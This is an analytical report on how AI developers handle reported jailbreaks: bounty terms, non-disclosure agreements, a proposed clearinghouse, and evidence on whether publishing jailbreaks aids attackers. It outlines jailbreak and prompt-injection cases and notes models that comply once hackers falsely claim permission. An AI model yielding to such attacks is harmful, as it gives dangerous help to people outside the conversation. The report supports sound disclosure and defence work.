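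But Google's argument about what to pay for and what to promise doesn't justify leaving researchers without an address to write to, and a long-term effort also needs examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the channels Google offers inside its products. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which produces no receipt. The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, and Google warns that it may not act on reports. Neither has a place to describe how a jailbreak works.

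A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to swear affects only the user's own session, but one that helps somebody build a weapon can harm people outside it. A company could reasonably exclude reports of narrow jailbreaks that provide little uplift and accept reports of universal ones, or of any that give dangerous help.

The harms that appear in public reports differ from those companies accept reports about. Piao and colleagues linked about 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to companies in their study. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the entries, but only 5% of companies accept reports about such content. The database relies heavily on press coverage, which probably inflates the 41% figure. Piao and colleagues ask companies to track this content and share the data, but not to include it in their bounty programs.

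### The terms of three programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for universal jailbreaks that get biological information out of their models. OpenAI (2026) made its bounty a permanent private programme in July, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) has terms dated 16 March. Anthropic's separate programme for hacking jailbreaks followed the dispute over Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave described its terms in August.

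| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| What counts | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge | A new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful questions | A hacking jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 |
| Payment | $50,000, with smaller awards for partial success at OpenAI's discretion | Up to $35,000 | None |
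| Confidentiality | Non-disclosure agreement | Non-disclosure agreement, including for repaired jailbreaks | No agreement, but the finder coordinates the date of publication with Anthropic |
| Telling other developers | No permission in the published terms | Only with Anthropic's consent | Allowed |
| Appeal | None announced | None announced | None announced |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the two paid programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published terms mention only biology. Someone with a jailbreak like the one Barton-Cooper reported to xAI, which produced guidance on a chemical weapon, apparently couldn't claim payment from either programme.

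They also say that a researcher outside these programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak about such weapons. This is slightly too strong for Anthropic. Jailbreaks are out of scope under the rules of its public bug bounty, revised in May 2026, but Anthropic gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. It offers no payment for these reports.

Rewards have risen quickly. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reports that Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in August 2024. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offers up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of an unreleased system. OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal biological jailbreak from $25,000 in July. For ordinary security flaws, Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports base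 payments of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. OpenAI's $50,000 jailbreak reward is higher than its base payment for most critical software flaws, but well below the maximum.

Researchers currently have to choose between payment and openness, because the biological programmes pay but require confidentiality, while the hacking programme allows disclosure but does not pay.

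### Non-disclosure agreements

Some of this secrecy is easy to justify. Anthropic gives participants the harmful questions it wants them to try, and an attacker who saw a leaked copy would learn what the company considers most dangerous. Participants may also learn how the classifiers work. Someone could use a working prompt to hurt people the day it is posted, and without an agreement the company can rely only on the participant's good intentions. Even a jailbreak the company has blocked can be worth keeping secret, because it may still work on another company's model or work again after small changes.

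Unlike an embargo, these confidentiality agreements let the company keep a finding secret forever. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent, and set no end date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) applied its agreement to all prompts, completions, findings and communications.

Under the agreement for Anthropic's programme, participants may say that they took part but not that they succeeded, so the public hears about the safeguards mainly from the company that built them. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and later appraised the Fable 5 report, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid.

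Participants may also be unable to warn other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. Anthropic's wording seems fairly clearly to forbid such warnings, since telling OpenAI about a jailbreak is disclosing it outside the programme. A participant could argue that the agreement doesn't cover a technique they had already found on OpenAI's model, but few people would want to risk a legal dispute with Anthropic.

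Anthropic takes almost the opposite position on ordinary security flaws. In its *Responsible disclosure policy*, it asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it to each company separately, and in its bug bounty rules it promises never to restrict reports of similar vulnerabilities elsewhere. A researcher can therefore tell other companies about a bug that exposes customers' files, but needs permission to tell them about a jailbreak that could help somebody spread a disease.

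Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. It would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after the flaw is repaired or a fixed period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and any other developer whose models are affected. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had loosened its confidentiality terms to let its Glasswing partners share vulnerability findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public. This is a useful precedent but not a direct one, because those findings concern flaws in software rather than in language models.

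Anthropic could answer that biology needs stricter rules than hacking because software makers can patch a vulnerable program, but no one can similarly fix the human body's vulnerabilities. That is a good reason to keep the prompts and outputs secret permanently, but it doesn't justify stopping a researcher from announcing that they found a universal jailbreak in March and that the company fixed it in May.

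### Grading in private

Secrecy also makes a developer's grade harder to challenge. Anthropic pays according to an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and judges submissions at its sole discretion. Suppose a participant submits a jailbreak and Anthropic replies that the answers are too vague to earn a reward. The participant may think a biologist would disagree, but the agreement doesn't let them show the answers to one.

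A company has some reason to keep a biological rubric private, because a detailed one would reveal which facts an attacker needs. It could still let an outside expert with the right clearance apply the rubric to a disputed case. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and have the company publish enough of the rubric for any specialist to use, along with granting the right of appeal described earlier. Researchers who submit hacking jailbreaks are better placed even without an appeal, because Anthropic has published its draft severity scale. They can grade their own findings and, after the agreed date, argue about the grade in public.

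Disappointed researchers may go elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, disliked the agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty and complained that participants had no recourse after a rejection. A few angry comments can't show how many capable people stay away. But Anthropic itself has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, somebody might sell a jailbreak on a black market.

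### Does fear of lawsuits keep developers silent?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest, drawing on a 2024 warning by legal scholars, that some developers ignore reports to avoid creating evidence of negligence. They also note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI withdrew its support after a public backlash, and Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start.

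OpenAI's testimony is good evidence that the company worries about liability, but it gives little reason to think that any developer ignores reports because of that worry. OpenAI itself runs one of the two paid programmes for biological jailbreaks. xAI was the company that sent Barton-Cooper only an automatic response, and neither he nor Gleave has direct evidence of its motives.

It also isn't clear that fear of liability would lead a company to ignore reports. The sender keeps a dated copy of the email, and if somebody later used the jailbreak to hurt people, a company that never answered the warning might look worse in court than one that investigated promptly. A cautious lawyer would probably worry more about what the company's own staff write down, such as a high severity grade or an admission that the repair is late. Fear of liability could therefore lead the company to send a polite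 reply with no grade or reasons, rather than not reply at all.

Response times could help settle the question. If companies fear lawsuits, they should be slower to acknowledge a report about a chemical weapon than one about a rude poem. If they are short of staff, both reports should wait about equally long. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no such comparison, so fear of liability remains a plausible guess.

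### What a developer owes the reporter

A reporter who agrees to keep quiet gives up the chance to warn other people, so the developer should use the period of silence to repair the flaw and keep the reporter informed. The rules of Anthropic's public bug bounty are a reasonable start. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, evaluate it promptly, keep the reporter updated, protect their identity and credit them if they wish. It also promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, but it reserves "sole discretion" to decide what counts as good faith, which Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024.

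These promises apply to people who report vulnerabilities, but the rules don't specify whether they also cover someone who emails a jailbreak. Many companies promise less. Piao and colleagues found commitments about response times in 65% of the policies that mention AI and 31% of those that don't. They found safe harbours in 67% and 18%, respectively.

For a jailbreak, a developer should also:

- say whether it reproduced the result, on which version and in how many attempts
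- give reasons for the severity grade, and a date for the next decision
- tell the reporter which other developers it has warned
- explain what it changed, and let the reporter repeat the attack without losing their account
- put an end date on any silence it asks for.

People who report a vulnerability need to know what changed, because "resolved" can mean that the model now refuses or only that someone closed the ticket. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes a researcher who worked with Carnegie Mellon's CERT team and found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. He says that Anthropic marked both as resolved, that one later worked again with the same prompts, and that the company didn't answer him.

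This is the researcher's account, which iGuRu.gr retells from an article in IEEE Spectrum. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic fixed the flaw and reintroduced it with a later model, or never fixed it. A developer can avoid this kind of dispute by running every reported prompt on each new model and, if one works again, telling the person who reported it.

### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse so that people who report jailbreaks don't have to depend on each developer's goodwill. It would accept submissions all year, after checking each submitter's identity. It would grade each jailbreak on a common scale, with outside specialists checking dangerous answers, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay them from a fund that the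 developers support, and release statistics on how long each company took to fix jailbreaks.

This would remove much of the conflict over confidentiality, because a finder could agree to keep the prompt secret and still be sure that all the affected companies had it. It would also take the decision about payment away from the company whose reputation suffers when a jailbreak succeeds.

The clearinghouse would create a security risk by holding working jailbreaks for everybody's models in one place. It could reduce this risk by deleting each prompt once the affected developers confirmed they had a copy, but it would then need those developers to run the later tests. Its independence would also need protection. If developers pay for the clearinghouse and help write the scale, the largest could threaten to leave over an unwelcome grade. Fixed contributions over several years would weaken that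 threat.

The clearinghouse would also have little power over a company that refused to act. CERT/CC can't force a software maker to fix a flaw either, but it can set a date and publish the details. That threat is less believable for a biological jailbreak, because publishing the method would endanger the people the clearinghouse exists to protect. The clearinghouse could announce only that a named company had left a serious jailbreak unrepaired for 90 days. This might embarrass a company that sells to governments and large businesses, but it might have much less effect on one that doesn't care.

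FLARE-AI can already pass reports to CERT/CC and could be a starting point for the clearinghouse, but it has no fund for rewards and no panel to grade jailbreaks. If the clearinghouse's published statistics counted a jailbreak as repaired when the developer closed the ticket, companies would have a reason to close tickets early. The clearinghouse should count a jailbreak as repaired only after an independent retest.

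### Sharing between developers

Developers can already exchange some of this information through the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement routinely to share jailbreak data and fixes, much as makers of self-driving cars might share crash data. A few hundred jailbreak attempts shared by one company could help another train its classifier before attackers try the same technique there.

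Anthropic's bounty terms let the company use, store, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely. Anthropic is therefore allowed to pass a jailbreak to OpenAI even though the person who found it is not, and the finder has no way of knowing whether Anthropic has done so.

A company that tells a rival about a jailbreak admits its own weakness and saves the rival some work. But an attack that used any company's model could bring new restrictions on all of them, so each has some interest in the others' safeguards. Without published figures on use of the agreement, outsiders can't tell which incentive is stronger. The Forum could publish the number of jailbreaks that members shared each quarter and the median delay before sharing, without revealing anything an attacker could use. Even when members share a jailbreak with each other, a developer outside the Forum would still need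 a separate warning.

### How developers treat flaws in other people's software

OpenAI and Anthropic also find flaws in other companies' software, and as finders they keep much more freedom than they give participants in their biological bounties. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI first reports flaws privately and normally waits for the software maker's consent before publishing. It can publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the maker doesn't respond or fails to act diligently, or if disclosure is essential to protect the public. A disagreement about severity can also be a reason to publish. OpenAI may tell CERT/CC-style coordinators and government agencies without the maker's consent. It doesn't commit to a fixed timetable, and says it generally won't take part in other companies' bug bounties.

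Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to repair a serious flaw before disclosing it, and 45 days for other flaws. If a software maker doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. Anthropic reasons that AI has sped up repairs, and that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

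None of these deadlines applies to jailbreaks in the companies' own models. Part of the difference is reasonable. Customers have to know about a software patch to install it, whereas a developer can change a hosted model without its users doing anything. Publishing a jailbreak could also help someone make a biological weapon, a risk that publishing a web browser flaw rarely carries.

These differences justify withholding the method of a biological jailbreak. They don't explain why OpenAI may take an unanswered report to a government agency when the published terms of its bounty don't give participants that right. They also don't explain why Anthropic gives a volunteer who maintains free software a 30-day deadline but sets itself no deadline for a jailbreak it has paid $35,000 to learn about.

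## Whether to publish: the arguments and the evidence

Whoever finds a jailbreak has to decide whether and when to publish it, because there is no fixed deadline like those for software vulnerabilities. Security researchers have measured some of the effects of publishing software vulnerabilities, but there is much less evidence for language models.

### Three positions on openness

Advocates of prompt publication argue that a company has less incentive to repair a flaw it can keep secret, because it saves the cost of the repair while its customers face a risk they don't know about. They add that if attackers already have the flaw, secrecy mainly protects the company's reputation, and disclosure would at least let customers switch the product off.

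In 2019, Rowan Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that could write fake news as a malicious actor might. They published the code, gave the larger versions to researchers who emailed them, and released those versions to everyone several months later. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, who interviewed Zellers, the team thought that malicious actors could easily build such a model and that defenders needed to study one. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, had thought that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous and had criticised OpenAI for withholding it. When his own team published a model, he accepted that it carried dangers and argued that these were a reason for openness.

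Zellers and Socher were defending the release of models, not the publication of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper's report to xAI, which got only an automated response, is a better example for jailbreaks. If a company ignores a private warning about chemical weapons, publicity may be the only way left for a researcher to put pressure on it.

Most security institutions prefer to publish after a fix or a deadline, whichever comes first. CERT/CC works this way, and so did the team that extracted ChatGPT's training data in 2023. This gives the vendor time to fix the flaw before attackers hear of it, and the deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, models this mathematically. In their model, a planner sets how long the flaw stays secret to minimise the cost to society, and the vendor decides how quickly to produce a patch.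 They conclude that neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure is best, because the planner can shorten the secret period to get the patch sooner.

The case for withholding is strongest when the harm could be grave and nobody has a fix. Publication then gives attackers a method and defenders little they can use. It also can't be undone once thousands of people have copied a prompt, whereas a researcher who waits can still publish later. OpenAI took this position temporarily over GPT-2. The confidentiality terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties now apply it to jailbreaks, and Anthropic's terms cover even those that have been fixed.

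These positions overlap more than their supporters' disputes suggest. For example, the narrower confidentiality agreement that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would keep the method secret permanently but eventually make the finding public. Few people who favour withholding want to keep a flaw from the developer who could fix it.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe propose choosing between the positions case by case, by comparing how much a piece of knowledge would help attackers with how much it would help defenders.

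Publication adds little to what attackers can do if they would have discovered the same things themselves or learned them from one another. The same is true for defenders. A paper warning of a flaw is redundant if the developer already knows about it.

Researchers often also argue for publishing on the grounds that another team will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule, because otherwise every team could publish on the grounds that the others will. But a researcher who knows that a rival's paper is coming out next week gains little by withholding alone, and should try to agree on a publication date with the rival.

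Publication also helps attackers and defenders only if they can use what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe think it most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a finding but could not have made it. Who falls in this zone depends on the form of the publication. A paper that explains an idea helps skilled readers, while finished code helps people who could never have written it. A complete jailbreak prompt takes almost no skill to use, since a reader only has to paste it.

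Finally, defenders need an effective remedy and a way to spread it. Research on making a virus more dangerous may lead to a vaccine, but scientists still have no vaccine for HIV after decades of work. Blueprints for a uranium centrifuge are worse still, because they help bomb makers but not people building shelters. The greater the possible damage, the more good or harm publication can do, so a flaw in Facebook matters more than the same flaw in a small website.

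Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the non-security benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and holding companies to account. A researcher could therefore accept that a paper would help attackers slightly more than defenders and still have a good reason to publish it.

### Do the norms of software security carry over?

The case for publishing software vulnerabilities is strong on most of these questions, because patches are usually complete and spread quickly, and attackers have a fair chance of finding a bug themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded in 2020 that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

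Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits, as when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice. They also doubted that detection would solve the problem, because attackers can train a system to evade a detector, and somebody would have to monitor private telephone calls to catch a fake voice. Large technology companies also employ many AI researchers, so the defenders may be the most likely to make a discovery without reading the paper.

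These doubts apply unevenly to the flaws that researchers now find in language models.

| | Ordinary software bug | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Flaw in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a remedy? | Usually a complete patch | Usually a partial one that blocks a technique | Precautions around the model, but no repair of existing copies |
| Who has to act? | The vendor, then each customer | The developer | Every host, product maker and user |
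| How fast can the remedy spread? | Days to years, depending on who installs it | At once | Slowly, and never to everyone |
| What does an attacker need besides the report? | Often working attack code | Nothing, if the report contains the prompt | Nothing, if the report contains the prompt |

A hosted model is easier to protect than Shevlane and Dafoe's examples because its developer already processes every prompt and can look for attacks without additional surveillance. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the company disables malicious accounts and uses what it learns from them to change its classifiers and models. Attackers have responded by pooling accounts and registering new ones automatically, which makes bans less of a deterrent. The remedy is also usually partial, which supports Shevlane and Dafoe's doubt on this point.

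Another reason to doubt that software norms carry over to hosted models is that customers don't have to install the repair, so a private report to the developer achieves nearly all the immediate protection. The case for publication therefore depends on other benefits. It might put pressure on a slow developer or help researchers who are working on better defences.

Prompt injection is closer to a flaw in ordinary software, because the customer can often reduce the risk. A company that learns that its email assistant follows instructions from strangers can stop it from sending messages. For an open-weight model, everyone who runs a copy needs the warning, but attackers can keep using the flaw wherever the warning doesn't lead to a fix. Building owners with master-key locks were in a similar position. Shevlane and Dafoe add that locksmiths called the researcher who published that weakness irresponsible.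 He came from computer security, where publishing was normal.

### What happened after people published software flaws

There is reasonable evidence that publicity makes vendors patch flaws faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from CERT/CC with a public vulnerability database and compared how long vendors took to patch flaws before and after disclosure. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 10% chance of releasing a patch in a particular week, disclosure would raise it to about 23%.

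People don't choose at random which flaws to publish, so part of the difference could come from the flaws themselves. The data also cover vendors of the early 2000s. The effect probably runs in the same direction for AI companies, since they dislike bad publicity too, but nobody has measured its size for jailbreaks. A developer can also respond to pressure by quickly adding a classifier that blocks little more than the published prompt.

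Attackers are harder to observe than vendors. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) recorded traffic to 14 honeypots, computers connected to the internet only to attract attacks, so any traffic to them is suspicious. They recorded during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, then matched the traffic against known patterns of attack on 328 vulnerabilities chosen at random from a public catalogue.

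On average, vulnerabilities with a patch attracted more attacks than those that were still secret or had been published without one. But after allowing for the time since publication and patching, the researchers found that patching an already public flaw reduced attacks. Patching a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks that then faded, probably because a patch shows attackers what the flaw was and they rush to exploit it before everyone has installed the patch.

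That spike should be much smaller for a hosted chatbot, because attackers never receive the patch and no unpatched copies remain. An attacker may notice that the model now refuses something, but a refusal reveals much less than corrected code. Publishing a hosted jailbreak after a fix is therefore safer than publishing a software vulnerability after a patch, provided the fix works. This does not apply to open-weight models, because the old copies remain available to attack.

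Arora and colleagues also recorded attacks on unpublished flaws. These attacks rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly. Advocates of openness can fairly cite this as evidence that some attackers already know about flaws that researchers are keeping secret. But only 38 of the 328 flaws were secret in the first period and five in the last, so a few unusual flaws could have strongly affected the result. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at particular organisations, where an attacker would be most likely to use a valuable secret flaw.

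*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure sped up the spread of attacks, exposed a larger share of the target population to them, and raised the risk of a first attack after the report. According to a Temple University summary of the research, the total volume of attacks did not change, but attackers acted earlier and lost interest sooner.

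If the same happened with jailbreaks, full disclosure would do much more harm to a developer that needs a month to respond than to one that needs a day. Jailbreaks may spread even faster, since attackers don't have to turn a published prompt into working code. Newer tools are removing the delay of writing exploit code for software as well. Google has seen a North Korean group send thousands of prompts to an AI model to analyse known vulnerabilities and test the code that exploits them.

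### How often two people find the same flaw

The claim that attackers already know about a flaw depends on rediscovery, meaning that someone else finds the flaw independently. Two well-known 2017 studies of software vulnerabilities reached quite different rates. Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined more than 200 secret vulnerabilities and the code for exploiting them, and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mainly in web browsers and the Android phone system, and estimated rediscovery at 15% to 20% a year.

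The figures differ partly because they are based on different counts. The RAND figure includes only rediscoveries that became public, so it misses flaws that attackers found and kept secret. The higher figure comes largely from duplicate reports about products that many people were examining, some of them for money. Together the figures work out at roughly 0.5% to 1.8% a month, which is low compared with the claim that attackers will find everything anyway.

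Jailbreaks could have a much higher rediscovery rate. Anyone with an account can look for one without reading code, and AISI needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. This shows that specialists can find some jailbreak quickly, not that two people will find the same one. The difference matters less if an attacker only wants the forbidden answer and will use any jailbreak that gets it. Withholding one jailbreak then protects nobody while ten equally powerful ones are easy to find, but it protects people much better when a model's safeguards are strong and good jailbreaks are scarce.

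### An illustration with a 30-day fix

Suppose a researcher finds a serious jailbreak in a hosted model. The developer needs 30 days to fix it, and each month there is a 10% chance that an attacker discovers it independently. These numbers are invented to show what the decision depends on, and 10% a month is far above the rediscovery rates for software vulnerabilities.

One way to compare the choices is to count the days in a 360-day year on which an attacker has the jailbreak and it still works. If the researcher publishes immediately, the exposure is 30 days. If the researcher tells the developer privately and publishes after 90 days, or never, attackers have a 10% chance of finding the jailbreak in the month before the fix. On average they would find it halfway through that month and have 15 days to use it, so the expected exposure is 0.1 × 15, or 1.5 days. If the researcher tells nobody,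 there is no fix, and the chance that an attacker finds the jailbreak within the year is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%.

Now suppose the flaw is in an open-weight model and nobody can fix the existing copies. The last column of the table also assumes that precautions, such as filters installed by hosting services, protect 80% of users starting on the 30th day after the researcher reports or publishes the flaw.

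| Choice | Hosted model, fixed in 30 days | Open-weight model, no protection | Open-weight model, 80% of users protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish immediately | 30 days | 360 days | 96 days |
| Report privately, publish after 90 days | 1.5 days | 283 days | 58 days |
| Report privately, never publish | 1.5 days | 155 days | 32 days |
| Tell nobody | 155 days | 155 days | 155 days |

For the hosted model, the important thing is that the developer gets the report. Publishing after the fix adds no exposure, so even a small benefit to science or public accountability justifies it. Publishing before the fix increases exposure even if it pressures the developer to work faster. A fix made two and a half times as fast would take about 12 days instead of 30, but the exposure would still be eight times that under the embargo.

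The result changes if the developer is slow and would take 180 days to finish a fix without pressure. A private report that is never published then leaves an expected exposure of 46 days. Immediate publication does better only if it gets the fix finished in under 46 days, about four times as fast, and the software estimate would cut the 180 days only to about 72. An embargo does better than either if the developer meets the deadline on day 90, because the expected exposure is then only 13 days. If the developer ignores the deadline and hurries only after publication, the expected exposure is about 49 days, roughly the same as if the report were never published.

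Keeping the flaw in the open-weight model secret delays attackers but doesn't stop them. With a 10% chance of finding it each month, an attacker would need about nine and a half months on average. That may be long enough if most people will have moved to a newer model by then. Otherwise, the delay helps only defenders who know they should prepare. Publishing immediately is better than telling nobody if precautions protect more than about 62% of users, but private warnings are better still when they can reach the same people.

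These results depend heavily on the rate of rediscovery. At 1% a month, which is closer to the rate in the software studies, telling nobody about the hosted jailbreak leads to only 21 days of exposure in the year, fewer than immediate publication. At 10%, it leads to five times as many days as publication. Claims that secrecy is useless or that publication is reckless therefore rest on an implicit assumption about this rate.

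The table also gives every exposed day the same weight. After publication, thousands of people may have the method, while an attacker who discovers it alone will probably keep it secret. Immediate publication is therefore worse than the figures indicate. But customers who read about the jailbreak may protect themselves before the developer does, and the first column omits this benefit.

### Do criminals use published jailbreaks?

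Criminals and government hackers try public jailbreaks. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) examined how known government-backed hacking groups used its Gemini chatbot, and found a "handful of cases" in which they pasted in public jailbreak prompts with small changes. All the attempts failed. One group tried two public prompts to get code for overwhelming a website with traffic, received a refusal and gave up.

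Google could examine only the groups it had identified, and it may have been less likely to notice a group that used a published jailbreak successfully. It was also reporting on its own product. The study is good evidence that some serious attackers relied on other people's prompts in 2024, but weaker evidence that those prompts never work.

More recent evidence suggests that public prompts have become less useful. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that people who asked for Claude jailbreaks on criminal forums were told that easy public ones were no longer available. Others complained that new ones were expensive to develop because AI companies eventually close the accounts. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* describes the early prompts as unverified and often useless. It found that jailbreaks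 still circulated on forums, code-sharing sites and Telegram between July 2025 and July 2026, but that users were moving to other methods.

Some criminals now buy jailbreaks that they used to copy. ZeroFox reports that in June 2026 a member of a criminal forum asked whether anyone had tested a jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and said that cheap prompts were for sale on Telegram. In 2025 a strategist at the security company Darktrace told The Record that a market for jailbreaks as a service was emerging. A market could mean that good jailbreaks are scarce, in which case publishing one would give criminals for free what they now have to pay for. It could equally mean that sellers are cheating beginners with prompts that don't work. These reports come from security companies, which sell protection against these threats.

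Many attackers don't seem to need a clever jailbreak. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a study by Cisco's Talos group of AI sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. When a model refused, the hackers often persuaded it just by claiming they had permission to do the work. Google had also found hackers inventing respectable reasons for their requests. If such claims are enough, a paper about a sophisticated jailbreak adds little to what these attackers can do.

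This applies to hacking, where the same request may come from a criminal or a professional tester. A claim to need a biological weapon is much less credible. None of these reports covers such attempts, so they don't support publishing jailbreaks for biology. Getting past the safeguard is also only part of an attack. Talos found that novices struggled to get beyond building their tools, while experienced hackers gained much more.

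The clearest cases of criminals using published security research involve ordinary software flaws. The Talos study describes a French-speaking hacker who used AI to build an automated tool from public information about one critical vulnerability. He scanned 9,180 computers with the tool and stole passwords and source code from 54 systems. Google saw attackers experimenting with a public collection of more than 85,000 vulnerability cases that a Chinese bug bounty platform had gathered between 2010 and 2016. Somebody had repackaged the collection to make an AI model better at finding similar flaws.

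That second case weakens the usual argument that a report becomes harmless after a patch. The flaws were at least ten years old, but a model could learn from the whole set where to look for new ones. A large archive of repaired jailbreaks might be useful in the same way to both attackers and developers training classifiers.

Security researchers published RAPTOR, a legitimate framework that makes an AI agent look for vulnerabilities, and Check Point later found members of a criminal forum sharing it. This doesn't prove that anyone used it in an attack.

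None of the reports traces a successful attack to a jailbreak in an academic paper. There are several possible explanations, with different implications for whether to publish. Developers may have blocked the published methods in time, researchers may have withheld the dangerous methods, or attackers may have had easier options. Investigators who recovered a prompt also may not have tried to find out where it came from.

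### The facts that divide the positions

Developers already have some of the data that could settle these questions. When two people who haven't been in contact submit the same jailbreak to a bounty programme, the developer sees a rediscovery. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish the share of submissions that are duplicates and the time between them. This rate might overstate how often criminals would find the same jailbreak, because bounty programmes pay specialists to work on the same set challenge. The companies would also have to say how similar two prompts must be to count as one jailbreak. Even a rough figure would be better than one borrowed from web browsers.

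To find out whether publication leads to misuse, a developer could search its logs for a technique before and after a paper describes it. It could then compare the results with those for jailbreaks that researchers reported in the same month but kept private. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre keeps a collection of posts from underground forums, which *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) uses to study criminals' interest in AI. Researchers could search this collection to see how soon a published jailbreak appears on the forums and whether the people sharing it link to a paper.

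A clearinghouse could test the effect of deadlines by randomly assigning minor jailbreaks to 30-day or 90-day embargoes and comparing how quickly developers fix them, with an independent retest to confirm each fix. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the software research, which is that people choose which flaws to publish. For open-weight models, the most useful figure would be the share of downloads and hosted copies that still lack protection several months after a warning.

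Better data would probably reduce disagreement about publishing ordinary jailbreaks, but it would help less with those that could aid a biological attack. Suppose publishing a jailbreak added a one-in-a-million chance of an attack that killed ten million people. The expected loss would be ten lives, more than enough to justify keeping the prompt secret, but no study of attack logs could detect a change that small. People who favour withholding the prompt therefore have to rely on expert judgement of the risk, and those who favour openness can reasonably ask how the experts arrived at their estimate.

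## What to print, withhold or share with vetted readers

A team that decides to publish a jailbreak paper still has to choose how much to include, because an attacker can do far more with a prompt than with a success rate.

| Material | What defenders gain | What attackers gain | What researchers usually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the flaw | Users can take precautions, and other developers can check their models | A reason to look for it | Print it |
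| General description | An idea of which safeguard failed | A direction to search, or sometimes the whole method | Print it, in varying detail |
| Success rates | Evidence of which models need work | A model to try first | Print them |
| Exact prompts | Test cases for a repair | A working attack that takes no skill | Often withhold them, with access on request |
| Attack code | A way to test their own systems | A supply of new attacks | Some release it and some don't |
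| Harmful outputs | Proof that the scores are right | Any useful instructions they contain | Withhold them or print short extracts |
| Datasets of harmful requests | A common test for comparing models | Usually little | Print some and keep some private |
| Altered model weights | A model for studying defences | A model that doesn't refuse | No settled practice |

Once the embargo has ended, researchers can normally report that the flaw exists and how often the attack succeeds. Publishing success rates for each model helps attackers choose a target, but it also helps customers decide which model to avoid. It is harder to judge whether to print a general description of the attack. Readers may need months to reproduce a complicated attack from the description, but it may be all they need for a simple one.

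### Prompts, code and data

Whether to print an exact prompt depends on how much work it would save an attacker. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, withholds its prompts because their precise wording could help attackers without adding much to the research. It names the general approaches because they were already public. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) includes the text used against an AI agent because the researchers thought others could easily rediscover it.

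*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a plan to publish all the study's code, data and prompts. The website flaws it covers were already public, and it assumes from later version numbers that the developers patched them. Even if they did, websites whose owners haven't installed the patches are still vulnerable.

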